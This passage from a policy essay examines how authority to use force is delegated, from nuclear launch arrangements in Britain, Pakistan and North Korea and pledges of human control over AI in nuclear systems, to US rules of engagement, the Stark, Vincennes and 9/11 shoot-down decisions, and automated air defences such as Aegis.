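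Who holds the authority therefore depends on what the prime minister's letter says, which nobody else has read. If it orders the captain to fire, or to hold fire, the decision remains the prime minister's and the captain judges only whether the trigger has occurred. If it leaves the choice to the captain, the whole decision has been pre-delegated by someone no longer alive to revoke it. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on a British defence blog, argues that the letters matter far less than their near-mythical reputation suggests. That is probably right for most crises, since a captain reads the letter only after every other arrangement has failed.

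### Pakistan's short-range missiles

The argument over Pakistan concerns the Nasr, a ballistic missile with a range of 60 kilometres, which Pakistan first flew successfully in 2011. Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes a description of it as a "quick response system" that can fire and move away before the enemy shoots back. Critics worry that because a weapon like this has to be close to the fighting, headquarters may be unable to reach its crew and Indian troops may soon overrun it.

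Pakistani officials say that control of nuclear weapons is centralized. In October 2006, General Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal, told an American audience that "no delegation of authority concerning nuclear weapons is planned". The quotation appears in *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons*, a text copied on a blog. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Pakistan reportedly stores its warheads apart from its missiles. Khan (2024) writes that a 2010 act gave the division and the joint services headquarters authority over all nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan's TNW and the state's security paradigm* argues that this central system reduces both the fear of pre-delegation and the "use or lose" problem, in which a crew fires a weapon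 to avoid losing it.

Kidwai's statement is weaker than it sounds because he made it five years before the first successful Nasr test. Storing warheads apart from the missiles is also a peacetime practice. Khan calls peacetime management stable but expects a crisis to bring different problems. A commentary in the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, complains that the army has absolute control over the use of nuclear weapons, but that complaint is about civilian authority. An army can exclude civilians and still tightly control its own battery commanders.

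In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that a state that plans to absorb a nuclear strike and then retaliate can keep tight control of its weapons. A state that uses nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion may need to give commanders control of them, so that they can still be used on the battlefield when the leaders are out of reach. Narang also thinks it is misleading to sort states into those that delegate and those that do not. He argues that every state eventually gives up the ability to prevent use, regardless of who has formal authority to order it, and that states differ in when they do so.

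Suppose a Nasr launcher stands 20 kilometres behind the border and an Indian column advances from the border at 5 kilometres an hour, so the crew has four hours before it arrives. If the warheads are still in a distant store, the missile is useless. If headquarters has already sent them forward, the crew can probably fire them, and only locks, discipline and a working radio keep the decision under central control. *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons* rates the locks as less sophisticated than American ones but reliable enough.

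Pakistan may be telling the truth about its present rules, and the analysts may still be right about what those rules would be on the third day of a war. Official denials cannot settle the question, because they can be false, as President Johnson's was in 1964. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) reports less confidence in its estimates for Pakistan than in those for most nuclear-armed states, because accurate data are scarce.

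Pakistan's new Army Rocket Force, which Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced in August 2025, could reduce the pressure to delegate launch authority. *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026), an analysis in the Indian magazine The Week, interprets the force as a way to give Pakistan more room to fight a conventional war. If conventional missiles can slow an invasion, Pakistan has less need to send nuclear ones to the front.

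### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's assembly passed its nuclear forces law on 8 September 2022. The law leaves Kim Jong Un with sole authority over nuclear use, but if an attack endangers his command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance". According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, this provision was new and was meant to deter a "decapitation strike", an attack to kill the leadership, which American and South Korean forces have simulated in exercises.

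The word "automatically" in the provision need not refer to a machine. Ankit Panda, an analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thinks it may mean that a senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim died. Other analysts, in Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, warn that delegating launch authority to lower commanders during a crisis would raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation. The published provision does not specify which arrangement Kim intends.

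The trigger is much looser than the British or Soviet ones. Kim does not have to be dead or out of contact, and the attack does not have to be nuclear. Another provision of the law, listed in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, permits nuclear use when an attack on the command body "has been carried out or is imminent", so a North Korean officer might act on a prediction of an attack. In September 2023 the assembly also wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution.

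### False triggers

The mistakes in this table are hypothetical, and they follow from the arrangements as former officers, officials and analysts describe them.

| Arrangement | Who would decide | What could pass for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, once switched on | The duty officers | An accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow that also kills the leaders |
| British letters | The prime minister in advance, or the captain if the letter leaves it to him | A long failure of British transmitters or of the submarine's own receivers |
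| Nasr, if Pakistan delegated it | A commander near the front | A limited raid that looks like an invasion, while jamming cuts the link to headquarters |
| North Korean law | Kim, or perhaps an official he has designated | A cyberattack, or a conventional strike that lands near a command post |

Perimeter's conditions are strict enough that an earthquake or a dead telephone line would not meet them all. But they concern whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, and none of the steps Yarynich describes establishes who fired it. Leaders also switch the system on in a crisis, when duty officers are most likely to expect an attack.

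The British captain has the best chance of discovering a mistake, because a hidden submarine loses little by waiting. If broadcast failures last an hour on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, only about one in 55 would last at least four hours, and one in 3,000 at least eight. Real failures can last longer, since a broken aerial on the submarine stays broken until somebody finds it, but the captain has time to look for it. The Pakistani crew in the earlier example has four hours at most, and a North Korean officer with orders to act "immediately" has no time to check.

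### Secrecy and deterrence

Perimeter could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it, so keeping it secret defeated that purpose. It could still have helped Soviet leaders in a way that did not depend on the enemy knowing about it. If they trusted the system, they could wait to see whether a radar warning was real, because retaliation no longer depended on their launching before the attack landed.

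Britain acknowledges its letters of last resort but keeps their contents secret. An attacker therefore has to allow for the possibility that the submarine captain will fire, whatever the prime minister wrote. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless slaughter can order the captain not to fire without weakening deterrence, as long as the order stays secret.

Pakistan has refused to either adopt or reject a no-first-use pledge, and it keeps its operational plans secret. This ambiguity is useful to Pakistan because official assurances of central control calm governments that fear an unauthorised launch, while Indian planners still cannot be sure that a local commander would wait for orders. But India also has to guess which military advance would bring a nuclear response, and it may guess wrong.

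North Korea chose to make its law public, and the state news agency KCNA announced it the next day in *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). Chad O'Carroll, founder of NK News, thought the conditions were vague so that American and South Korean planners would hesitate over a wider range of actions. Outsiders cannot check whether the advance plan exists or would work, but the threat can deter them even if they are not fully convinced, because an attacker who wrongly dismissed it would face a nuclear strike.

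### Commitments to human control

Several governments have promised that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, in a joint document for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Babel's *США закликають росію і Китай не давати штучному інтелекту контроль* reports that Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, repeated the pledge in May 2024 and invited China and Russia to match it. China did so that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must stay in charge of any choice to launch a nuclear weapon. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) presents this as the first such statement by the two countries.

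The promise rules out very few of the arrangements states are known to have made. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would comply because officers in the bunker decide whether to launch. A British letter would also comply, although the human decision in it may date from years before anyone acts on it. North Korea, which has not joined the promise, has the only policy that would break it, and only if "automatically" is meant literally.

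War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) objects more broadly that AI could raise the risk of an unintended launch even when a human still gives the order, for instance by passing on an undetected error or by speeding up events until humans cannot supervise them. It proposes that states instead agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at civil nuclear plants. The limit would have to be very low. If each of nine nuclear-armed states ran a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in fifty years would be about 4 per cent. It is hard to see how a state could measure such a small risk in a system it has never used.

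In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained. The resolution covered far more than the launch decision, which may be why governments that had already promised a human decision would not support it.

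Progress in 2026 was mostly verbal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In September Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar who takes part in an unofficial dialogue with American experts, asked the Chinese and American governments to define "meaningful human control" jointly. He warned in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that each could otherwise use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told a UN committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

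Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint declaration, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration's four points did not include human control of launch, according to the summary in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

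The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed separately that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* points out that Bessent did not describe a written text, a definition of a major operation or a way to verify compliance.

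## American standing rules of engagement

Only a handful of senior officers received advance authority over nuclear weapons, but every American unit commander has permission at all times to fire ordinary weapons in self-defence. This permission comes from a standing rule, which stays in force until it is withdrawn. The current one is instruction 3121.01B, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued on 13 June 2005 with the approval of the secretary of defense. Much of it is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, with the basic rules on self-defence left in full.

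The 2005 text appears to be still in force. Gary Corn, an Army colonel and lawyer, mentioned a revision under way in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016). But the 2005 version was still current when Army lawyers wrote *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of their handbook, around 2020, and it was the version the Pentagon released in 2023. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran, according to Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026), but a secretary of defense can loosen the rules for one operation without replacing the standing ones.

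### Self-defence without asking

Under the instruction, a unit commander always keeps an "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. A hostile act also includes force that obstructs American forces in their mission, and hostile intent includes the threat of such force. Because self-defence is an obligation, a captain who waits for permission and lets an attacker hit his ship has failed in a duty.

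Hostile intent is harder to identify than a hostile act, because a commander has to judge it before anybody has fired. The Joint Chiefs give examples of behaviour that might reveal it, but caution that no list can settle every case. Nearly all the examples are deleted from the public copy. People at any level may decide that an attack is imminent, using the facts they know at the time. The Joint Chiefs say that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so there is no fixed limit on how far off the expected attack may be.

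The commander's use of force must meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. Necessity exists as soon as somebody commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, and lasts only as long as that behaviour continues. A commander may therefore pursue an attacker who is still fighting or threatening, but not one who has given up. Proportionality allows enough force to respond decisively, even if that is more than the attacker used, but no more in nature, duration or scope than the response requires. A patrol under rifle fire from a village may answer with a machine gun, but may not keep shooting at the village after the threat has ended. If time and circumstances permit, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

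Self-defence removes every stage of the approval chain except detection, so a ship's crew must still identify an approaching aircraft before the commander fires. A superior's limits on a mission do not reduce the commander's right to defend the unit. However, a unit commander can restrict individual soldiers' self-defence, for example by telling them to hold fire until he orders them to shoot.

### What still needs approval

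Outside self-defence, the chain of command mostly controls which enemies the forces may attack and which unusual methods they may use. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members on sight, without waiting for a threatening act. The Army's lawyers describe this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status". Only certain people may declare a force hostile, and the paragraph naming them is missing from the public copy of the rules.

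Other permissions come as numbered "supplemental measures". The secretary of defense must approve those numbered 001 to 099. Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American forces in a region or for a particular function, approve those numbered 100 to 199. Measures in both ranges mostly allow actions that are otherwise off limits. Lower commanders control the rest and use them to restrict their own troops. Without such a restriction, a commander on an assigned mission may use any lawful weapon or tactic that is not reserved to a superior.

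| Use of force | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|
| Defending the unit, or American forces nearby | Nobody above the unit commander |
| Ordinary lawful weapons on an assigned mission | Nobody further, unless a superior has restricted them |
| Attacking members of a declared hostile force | Nobody further, after the declaration |
| Defending designated foreign forces or civilians | The president or the secretary of defense |
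| Intercepting ships at sea | The secretary of defense |
| Riot-control agents to protect a base | The combatant commander |

The last row comes from a sample message in the instruction, in which a fictional task-force commander, concerned about a high crime rate, asks for authority to use riot-control agents, including cayenne pepper spray, to protect his people and buildings. He could shoot an attacker without asking permission. The list of reserved measures seems to reflect legal and political sensitivity at least as much as the harm a weapon does.

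A commander who tightens the secretary's rules for his own troops must also notify the secretary as soon as practicable. This lets officials in Washington find out when units are fighting under stricter limits than they intended.

The Joint Chiefs set more graduated rules for responding to attacks on satellites. Any commander who controls a satellite may move it, turn it or switch it off to protect it. Before using force, commanders should consider how well they can see what is happening in orbit and prefer effects that are "localized, reversible, temporary". These rules resemble the hospital engineer's authority to disconnect machines, described earlier, because a mistaken response would do limited harm.

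### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

The Joint Chiefs issued the first worldwide standing rules for the Navy in 1981. According to Corn, their main purpose was to protect aircraft-carrier groups from a surprise Soviet attack. Soviet and American ships routinely shadowed each other, so the rules also had to keep captains from starting a war by overreacting to a minor provocation. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs extended the rules to all the armed forces and gave naval commanders standing authority to use force against an imminent attack as well as an actual one.

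On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. The Iraqis mistook it for a merchant ship bound for an Iranian port, and one of their Mirage jets fired two Exocet missiles at it. The Stark never fired a shot, and the explosions and fire killed 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that the rules were good enough for the ship to warn the aircraft and defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". He thought more permission would not have helped a crew that failed to use the authority it had. Corn notes that not everybody agreed, since later changes to the rules strengthened the authority to act in self-defence.

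The attack also helped bring about a Navy operation to protect Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag in the Gulf. The operation drew American warships further into the conflict. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain fired. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

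The two crews made opposite mistakes with broadly the same authority. By July 1988 any captain in the Gulf also knew what had happened to the Stark. That knowledge can make a captain willing to fire when he is less certain what an aircraft is, though it does not help him identify it.

How sure a captain should be that an aircraft is hostile before he fires depends on what else it could be. If firing would save 37 sailors from a hostile aircraft but kill 290 people on an airliner, it leads to fewer deaths on average only when he is more than about 89 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile (290 divided by 327). If only one in ten of the harmless aircraft he meets is an airliner, and the others carry a single pilot, the figure falls to about 45 per cent. A timetable of civilian flights can therefore matter as much as the wording of the rules. The instruction contains no such percentage,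 and few captains could estimate one in seven minutes.

In October 1988 the Joint Chiefs revised the rules again, mainly because commanders had applied the self-defence authority inconsistently in the two incidents. The 2005 version requires commanders, before firing at an aircraft, to consider how hard it is to identify, whether its crew might be lost, in distress or hijacked, and whether civilian aircraft are present. When feasible, a pilot should fly up to an unidentified aircraft and look at it. A ship already under attack from another direction may have no time for these sensible precautions.

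### Hostile intent in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, American troops had to judge hostile intent in people who looked like farmers, drivers or bystanders, because Taliban fighters lived and moved among them. A senior American military lawyer explained that in 2002 he looked for a man with a weapon as the sign of hostile intent, but that later the sign could be someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone, or a car at the gate that might hold either a bomb or just a family.

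Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, compared how American, French, German and British forces handled this. The study draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers. A project at Harvard Law School conducted some of them in 2012, and Gaston conducted the rest between 2014 and 2016. The interviewers typically put the same five situations to people:

- an enemy who seems about to fire but has not yet done so;
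- a man who has just fired and then dropped his weapon;
- a man who is carrying a heavy weapon but not using it;
- a man digging in the ground, perhaps to plant a bomb;
- a man on a telephone who may be reporting the troops' position.

American troops were the most ready to fire in these situations. Their rules treat firing in response to hostile intent as self-defence, so they always have the authority to do so. In most European armies, self-defence covers only an attack that is under way or about to begin. Firing on a more distant threat counts as offensive force, which needs separate authorisation.

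This distinction had large consequences from 2009, when NATO's commander in Afghanistan began issuing directives to reduce civilian deaths. The directives limited offensive force, so they could stop a German or British soldier from firing on hostile intent. They did not restrict Americans in the same way, although American commanders could still limit their own troops in particular situations. One German commander gave the example of a known bomb-maker working in a remote area, several days by road from any troops. He said Americans would consider the man a lawful target and Germans would not.

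Gaston found many cases in which ordinary behaviour looked like a threat. Troops killed civilians who came too close to checkpoints, ran away from night raids or dug irrigation ditches. American soldiers shot an unarmed man who was carrying a yellow fuel can across a river, because bomb-makers used such cans. He had no bomb-making materials. Elsewhere an anti-tank missile killed four women who were cutting grass with sickles on a hilltop, after a platoon commander decided they were carrying weapons.

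One investigator of violations of the laws of war called the American use of hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Gaston cites two American military studies with similar findings. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties happened in self-defence situations, and a Defense Department study listed mistaken perceptions of hostile intent among the leading causes.

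The first of these findings is weaker evidence against the broad definition than it seems. Most of the soldiers in Gaston's study said that nearly all their shooting was in self-defence or in response to hostile intent. If nine shots in ten are in self-defence, about nine in ten accidental killings will be too, whatever the definition. The comparison between armies is more useful, but it is not controlled. Many American units served longer tours in more violent areas, and the interviews give no rate of mistakes per patrol or per shot. They show convincingly how a broad definition leads to mistakes, but not how many deaths a narrower one would have prevented.

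Soldiers made fewer of these mistakes as they gained experience, though the definition did not change. Early in the Iraq war, American soldiers in some areas routinely shot people digging at night, until they learned that farmers dug then to avoid the heat. In 2012 a lawyer estimated that a third of soldiers had once mistaken someone digging by the road at night for an enemy, and said that no one still did. The instruction tells soldiers to judge by the facts they know, so a unit new to an area can follow it and still kill farmers by mistake.

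### The soldiers' reply

Many soldiers answer that narrow rules also get people killed. A British soldier told Gaston that a strict view of self-defence meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another said that the limits on responding to hostile intent made troops fight with one hand tied behind their backs. Some European soldiers held back because they were unsure what the limits were and feared prosecution at home.

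Gaston takes the complaint seriously, partly because restraint can also lead to civilian deaths. In the Central African Republic, French soldiers had orders to prevent violence but very little authority to use force. According to a human rights investigator, armed gangs who knew this sometimes threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers.

The interviews include no count of soldiers who died because they had to wait, so they cannot show how often this happened. An older case gives the argument firmer support. In October 1983 a car bomb killed 241 American servicemen at the Marine compound in Beirut. The Defense Department's commission concluded that the mission statement and the rules of engagement, which the Marines carried on two differently coloured cards, had contributed to a state of mind that left them less ready for such an attack. The commission's point was that men who spend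 months learning when not to shoot may, out of habit, react slowly when they have to.

Not all the Europeans wanted to keep their own rules. One German soldier thought the Americans' greater freedom "matched reality" and did not make them trigger-happy. Gaston recommends limiting how far in advance American soldiers may identify a threat, and giving Europeans clearer, more flexible authority to respond to indirect threats.

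### Corn's argument about personal and state self-defence

Corn criticizes the legal foundation of the American rules. An attack on a warship can reasonably be treated as an attack on its country, so it made sense for the Joint Chiefs to base naval rules on a state's right to defend itself. They took the words "inherent right" from Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which protects that right. They later applied the same framework to individual soldiers and small units. But a platoon that drives bandits away from a food-distribution point is not defending the United States as a nation, so in Corn's view the law on when states may use force is the wrong law for it.

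He traces two errors to this. First, soldiers' permission to use force broadened as American governments took a broader view of when a state may strike first. Eric Montalvo, a military lawyer whom Gaston cites, connects the 2005 wording on imminence to the Bush administration's 2002 national security strategy, which defended acting early against uncertain threats. Second, many soldiers came to believe that self-defence was a personal right that no commander could limit.

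Corn illustrates this with the case of Michael Behenna, a lieutenant who took a detainee into the Iraqi desert for an unauthorised interrogation, pointed a pistol at his head and shot him dead. Behenna claimed self-defence, saying the man had lunged for the gun. A court-martial sentenced him to 25 years in prison, which a senior officer reduced to 20. In 2013, 37 retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, arguing that a soldier in a combat zone should not automatically lose the right of self-defence by acting without authorisation. Corn thinks they were mistaken, but finds the mistake unsurprising in officers who had trained under these rules for their whole careers.

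The wording of the standing rules partly addresses Corn's objection. According to the Army's lawyers, the 2005 revision reworded the definitions to clarify that an individual's right of self-defense is not absolute and that unit commanders may restrict it. The belief that it is absolute may come more from training and habit than from the current wording. But mission limits do not restrict the commander's own right to defend the unit, so Corn's objection still applies at that level.

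He also shows how the exemption for self-defence weakens the approval chain elsewhere. Before the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, the Marines' orders declared no force hostile and limited them to self-defence, but required them to treat anyone openly carrying arms as showing hostile intent unless there was evidence to the contrary. In practice the Marines could attack a class of people on sight, as if somebody had declared that class hostile.

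Units did similar things on their own initiative. A military lawyer told Corn that units in Afghanistan often stretched the definition of hostile intent instead of asking headquarters for authority to attack. Soldiers interviewed by Gaston described leaving out wire or other bomb parts and shooting whoever picked them up. People under pressure will tend to describe an attack in whatever way avoids the need for approval.

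The practice has spread to air strikes far from any large body of American troops. In March 2016 American aircraft struck a training camp in Somalia and killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters. The United States justified the strike as defence against an imminent attack on African Union troops working with American forces.

Corn accepts that the vast majority of the disputed attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan were lawful on another ground, because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack civilians taking part in the fighting. He worries that soldiers will carry the habit into places with no war. When soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division went to Haiti to help after the 2010 earthquake, an Army lawyer reported that they arrived with an overly aggressive idea of self-defence from Afghanistan.

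Corn proposes treating soldiers as public officials who use force under authority delegated by the state. The state could then limit that authority, and a soldier acting outside his orders could not claim a separate personal right of self-defence. Rules for self-defence would come from the domestic and human rights law that governs officials, while attacks on an enemy would stay under the law of armed conflict. France, Germany and Britain already base their soldiers' self-defence on domestic law, and many of their soldiers in Afghanistan hesitated because they did not know how a court at home would judge them. Corn's proposal would need to specify what an official may do in a war zone, or American soldiers would face the same uncertainty.

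## Air defence and weapons that fire automatically

Defenders against aircraft and missiles may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, while soldiers judging hostile intent in Afghanistan often had minutes to watch a suspect. On 11 September 2001 the American military tried to run an approval chain nearly that fast and failed. By then, navies and armies had been letting machines make similar decisions for two decades, under instructions that a crew sets in advance.

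### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Before 11 September 2001, even permission to launch a fighter after a hijacked airliner had to pass through several offices. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff paper, describes the steps. An air traffic controller would report the hijacking up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic. A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for help, and the command centre would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense. Approval would then go down through NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, to a regional sector. The plan was for the fighter to follow five miles behind the airliner and watch, and it did not cover a hijacker who meant to crash.

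At 8:37 controllers in Boston bypassed this chain and telephoned the sector directly, nine minutes before the first aircraft hit the World Trade Center. That was the most notice the military got of any hijacking that morning. Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded air defence for the continental United States, told the sector to launch its fighters and said "we'd get permission later". At a 9/11 Commission (2003) hearing he listed the approvals he had skipped. Launching two jets too early would have done little harm, because he could call them back. But he did not think he could shoot down an airliner full of people without approval. "To my knowledge, I did not have the authority to shoot it down," he testified, according to UPI (2003).

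The final report of the 9/11 Commission (2004) reconstructs the order to fire.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93, the last hijacked airliner, crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10 | Fighter pilots over Washington hear "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Vice President Cheney authorises fighters to engage an aircraft supposedly 80 miles away |
| 10:18 | Cheney telephones President Bush, who confirms the order |
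| 10:31 | Arnold's staff send the permission to the sectors by instant message |

Cheney said he was relying on an earlier call in which Bush had agreed that pilots could fire. The Commission found no documentary evidence of that call, though the records are incomplete. Cheney rang Bush at 10:18 only because an aide, Joshua Bolten, suggested that he confirm the order.

The instant message reached the sector that controlled the fighters, but its officers did not pass the permission on to the pilots. The sector's commander said he did not know the order's ramifications. Two of his subordinates were unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. The pilots' only instruction was to identify aircraft by type and tail number. But at 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order, and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

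Cheney's chief of staff said he decided in about the time "it takes a batter to decide to swing". The message took another 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. The Commission estimated that if the passengers had not forced United 93 down, it would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, well before the message reached the sector.

A faster chain of command would still have passed on bad information. When Cheney first cleared pilots to destroy United 93, it had already crashed, and the Secret Service was probably following a display of its projected path. Around 10:30 he gave the same clearance for an aircraft reported five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

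Another group of pilots did receive permission. The Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base for fighters, and General David Wherley sent them up "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. An agent relayed these instructions from the White House by telephone. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about the Andrews fighters, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about them that morning either. By 10:45, some of the pilots circling Washington had permission to shoot and others did not, and a lost private plane could have met either group.

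The military may not have needed the president's permission to shoot down the hijacked aircraft on 11 September 2001. In August 2003 a member of the 9/11 Commission asked where the rule requiring it was written down, and the Commission's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the staff's preliminary answer. The staff found no statute. NORAD's standing rules let its commander declare an aircraft hostile and order an attack on it in peacetime. The rules were written with an attack from abroad in mind, but the staff found nothing that excluded one from inside the country. The staff concluded that authority to shoot may have existed below the president and the secretary of defense.

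Nobody on duty seems to have read the rules that way. At 10:11 the western sector asked which rules of engagement applied, and five minutes later it was told that peacetime rules were still in force. If the staff were right, NORAD's officers spent the morning waiting for authority when an existing grant might have covered the emergency.

### Delegation to named generals

Six days after the attacks, the president still had to approve each shoot-down, CNN (2001) reported. By 26 September he had delegated that authority to two regional commanders, to be used only as a "last resort". The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* names them as Arnold, for 48 states, and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz, for Alaska. Time's *Bush* quotes an interview with General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD: "If there's time, we'd still go to the president." Otherwise, he said, the standing orders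 had gone down to the regional level. According to *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (2001), a New York Times report, he meant an attack only seconds away, with no time to reach him or the president.

Eisenhower's nuclear commanders could act on their own only after losing contact with the president, but Arnold could do so even with a working telephone if calling would take too long. His condition is harder to check afterwards because, unlike a dead phone line, a general's estimate of the seconds remaining leaves no record.

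In May 2003 Major General Craig McKinley, Arnold's successor, testified that Eberhart had the authority to designate a civilian aircraft as hostile, and that emergency procedures could pass it to lower-ranking officers. He said that NORAD used the procedures "eight to 15 times a week" in real situations, or roughly 400 to 800 times a year. He probably meant the early steps, such as opening telephone lines or sending a fighter to look, since an odd tone in a pilot's voice could start them. Even so, the later steps had to catch hundreds of false triggers a year. If one case in a thousand had ended in a mistaken shoot-down, there would have been one every year or two.

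According to CBS News, Eberhart told reporters he feared crews would be "trigger hesitant" rather than trigger-happy. He said they went through repeated psychological screening and tests of the procedures, and that he had never heard of a pilot or missile operator who balked. But those tests involved no airliner with passengers aboard, so they are limited evidence of what a pilot would do.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

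A ship's crew has no time to call for permission to fire at a missile skimming the sea. From a radar 20 metres above the water, a missile flying at a height of 5 metres comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in just over 90 seconds, and at 1,000 metres a second in 28. Within that time the crew has to detect the missile, identify it and hit it. If a dozen missiles arrive together at the slower speed and one person needs 15 seconds to check each, six will reach the ship unchecked.

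Crews therefore make the decision earlier, in the form of settings.

| System | What the crew sets | What the system does automatically | How the crew stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on ships | Automatic or manual mode | Detects, tracks and fires at fast objects closing on the ship | A hold-fire control |
| Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers | Rules about a target's speed, height, range, bearing and identification signals | Launches missiles at any track that fits an active rule | A switch that blocks all launches |
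| Patriot, the US Army's main missile defence on land | Mode, defended area and the criteria for each class of target | Launches at tracks it has classified as missiles | Taking launchers off ready status, or an order to cease fire |

Phalanx is the simplest because it is the last defence. Its shells are effective to about a mile, which a slow missile covers in five seconds and a fast one in less than two. A person can choose when to switch the gun to automatic, but then has almost no time to judge each target. When Iraqi missiles hit the Stark in 1987, its Phalanx was on standby. Switching it on too freely is also dangerous. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx of a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, because an officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's range. Both airmen ejected safely.

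Aegis lets a crew set more specific rules. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, describes its settings in *Army of None* (2018). Crews write if-then rules called doctrine statements. A rule might cover only objects below a certain height that approach from the direction of an enemy coast faster than any airliner flies. Sailors can switch each rule on or off as the threat changes. In the more cautious modes, the system tracks a target and prepares the shot, but a person decides whether to fire. In Auto-Special mode, the system launches by itself at whatever fits the rule unless somebody intervenes.

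The crew can withdraw the weapon's permission to fire automatically by turning a switch, and must notice when a rule no longer suits the situation, because the machine cannot. Having a person decide each shot does not guarantee a better result. The captain of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, himself decided to fire on the Iranian airliner.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

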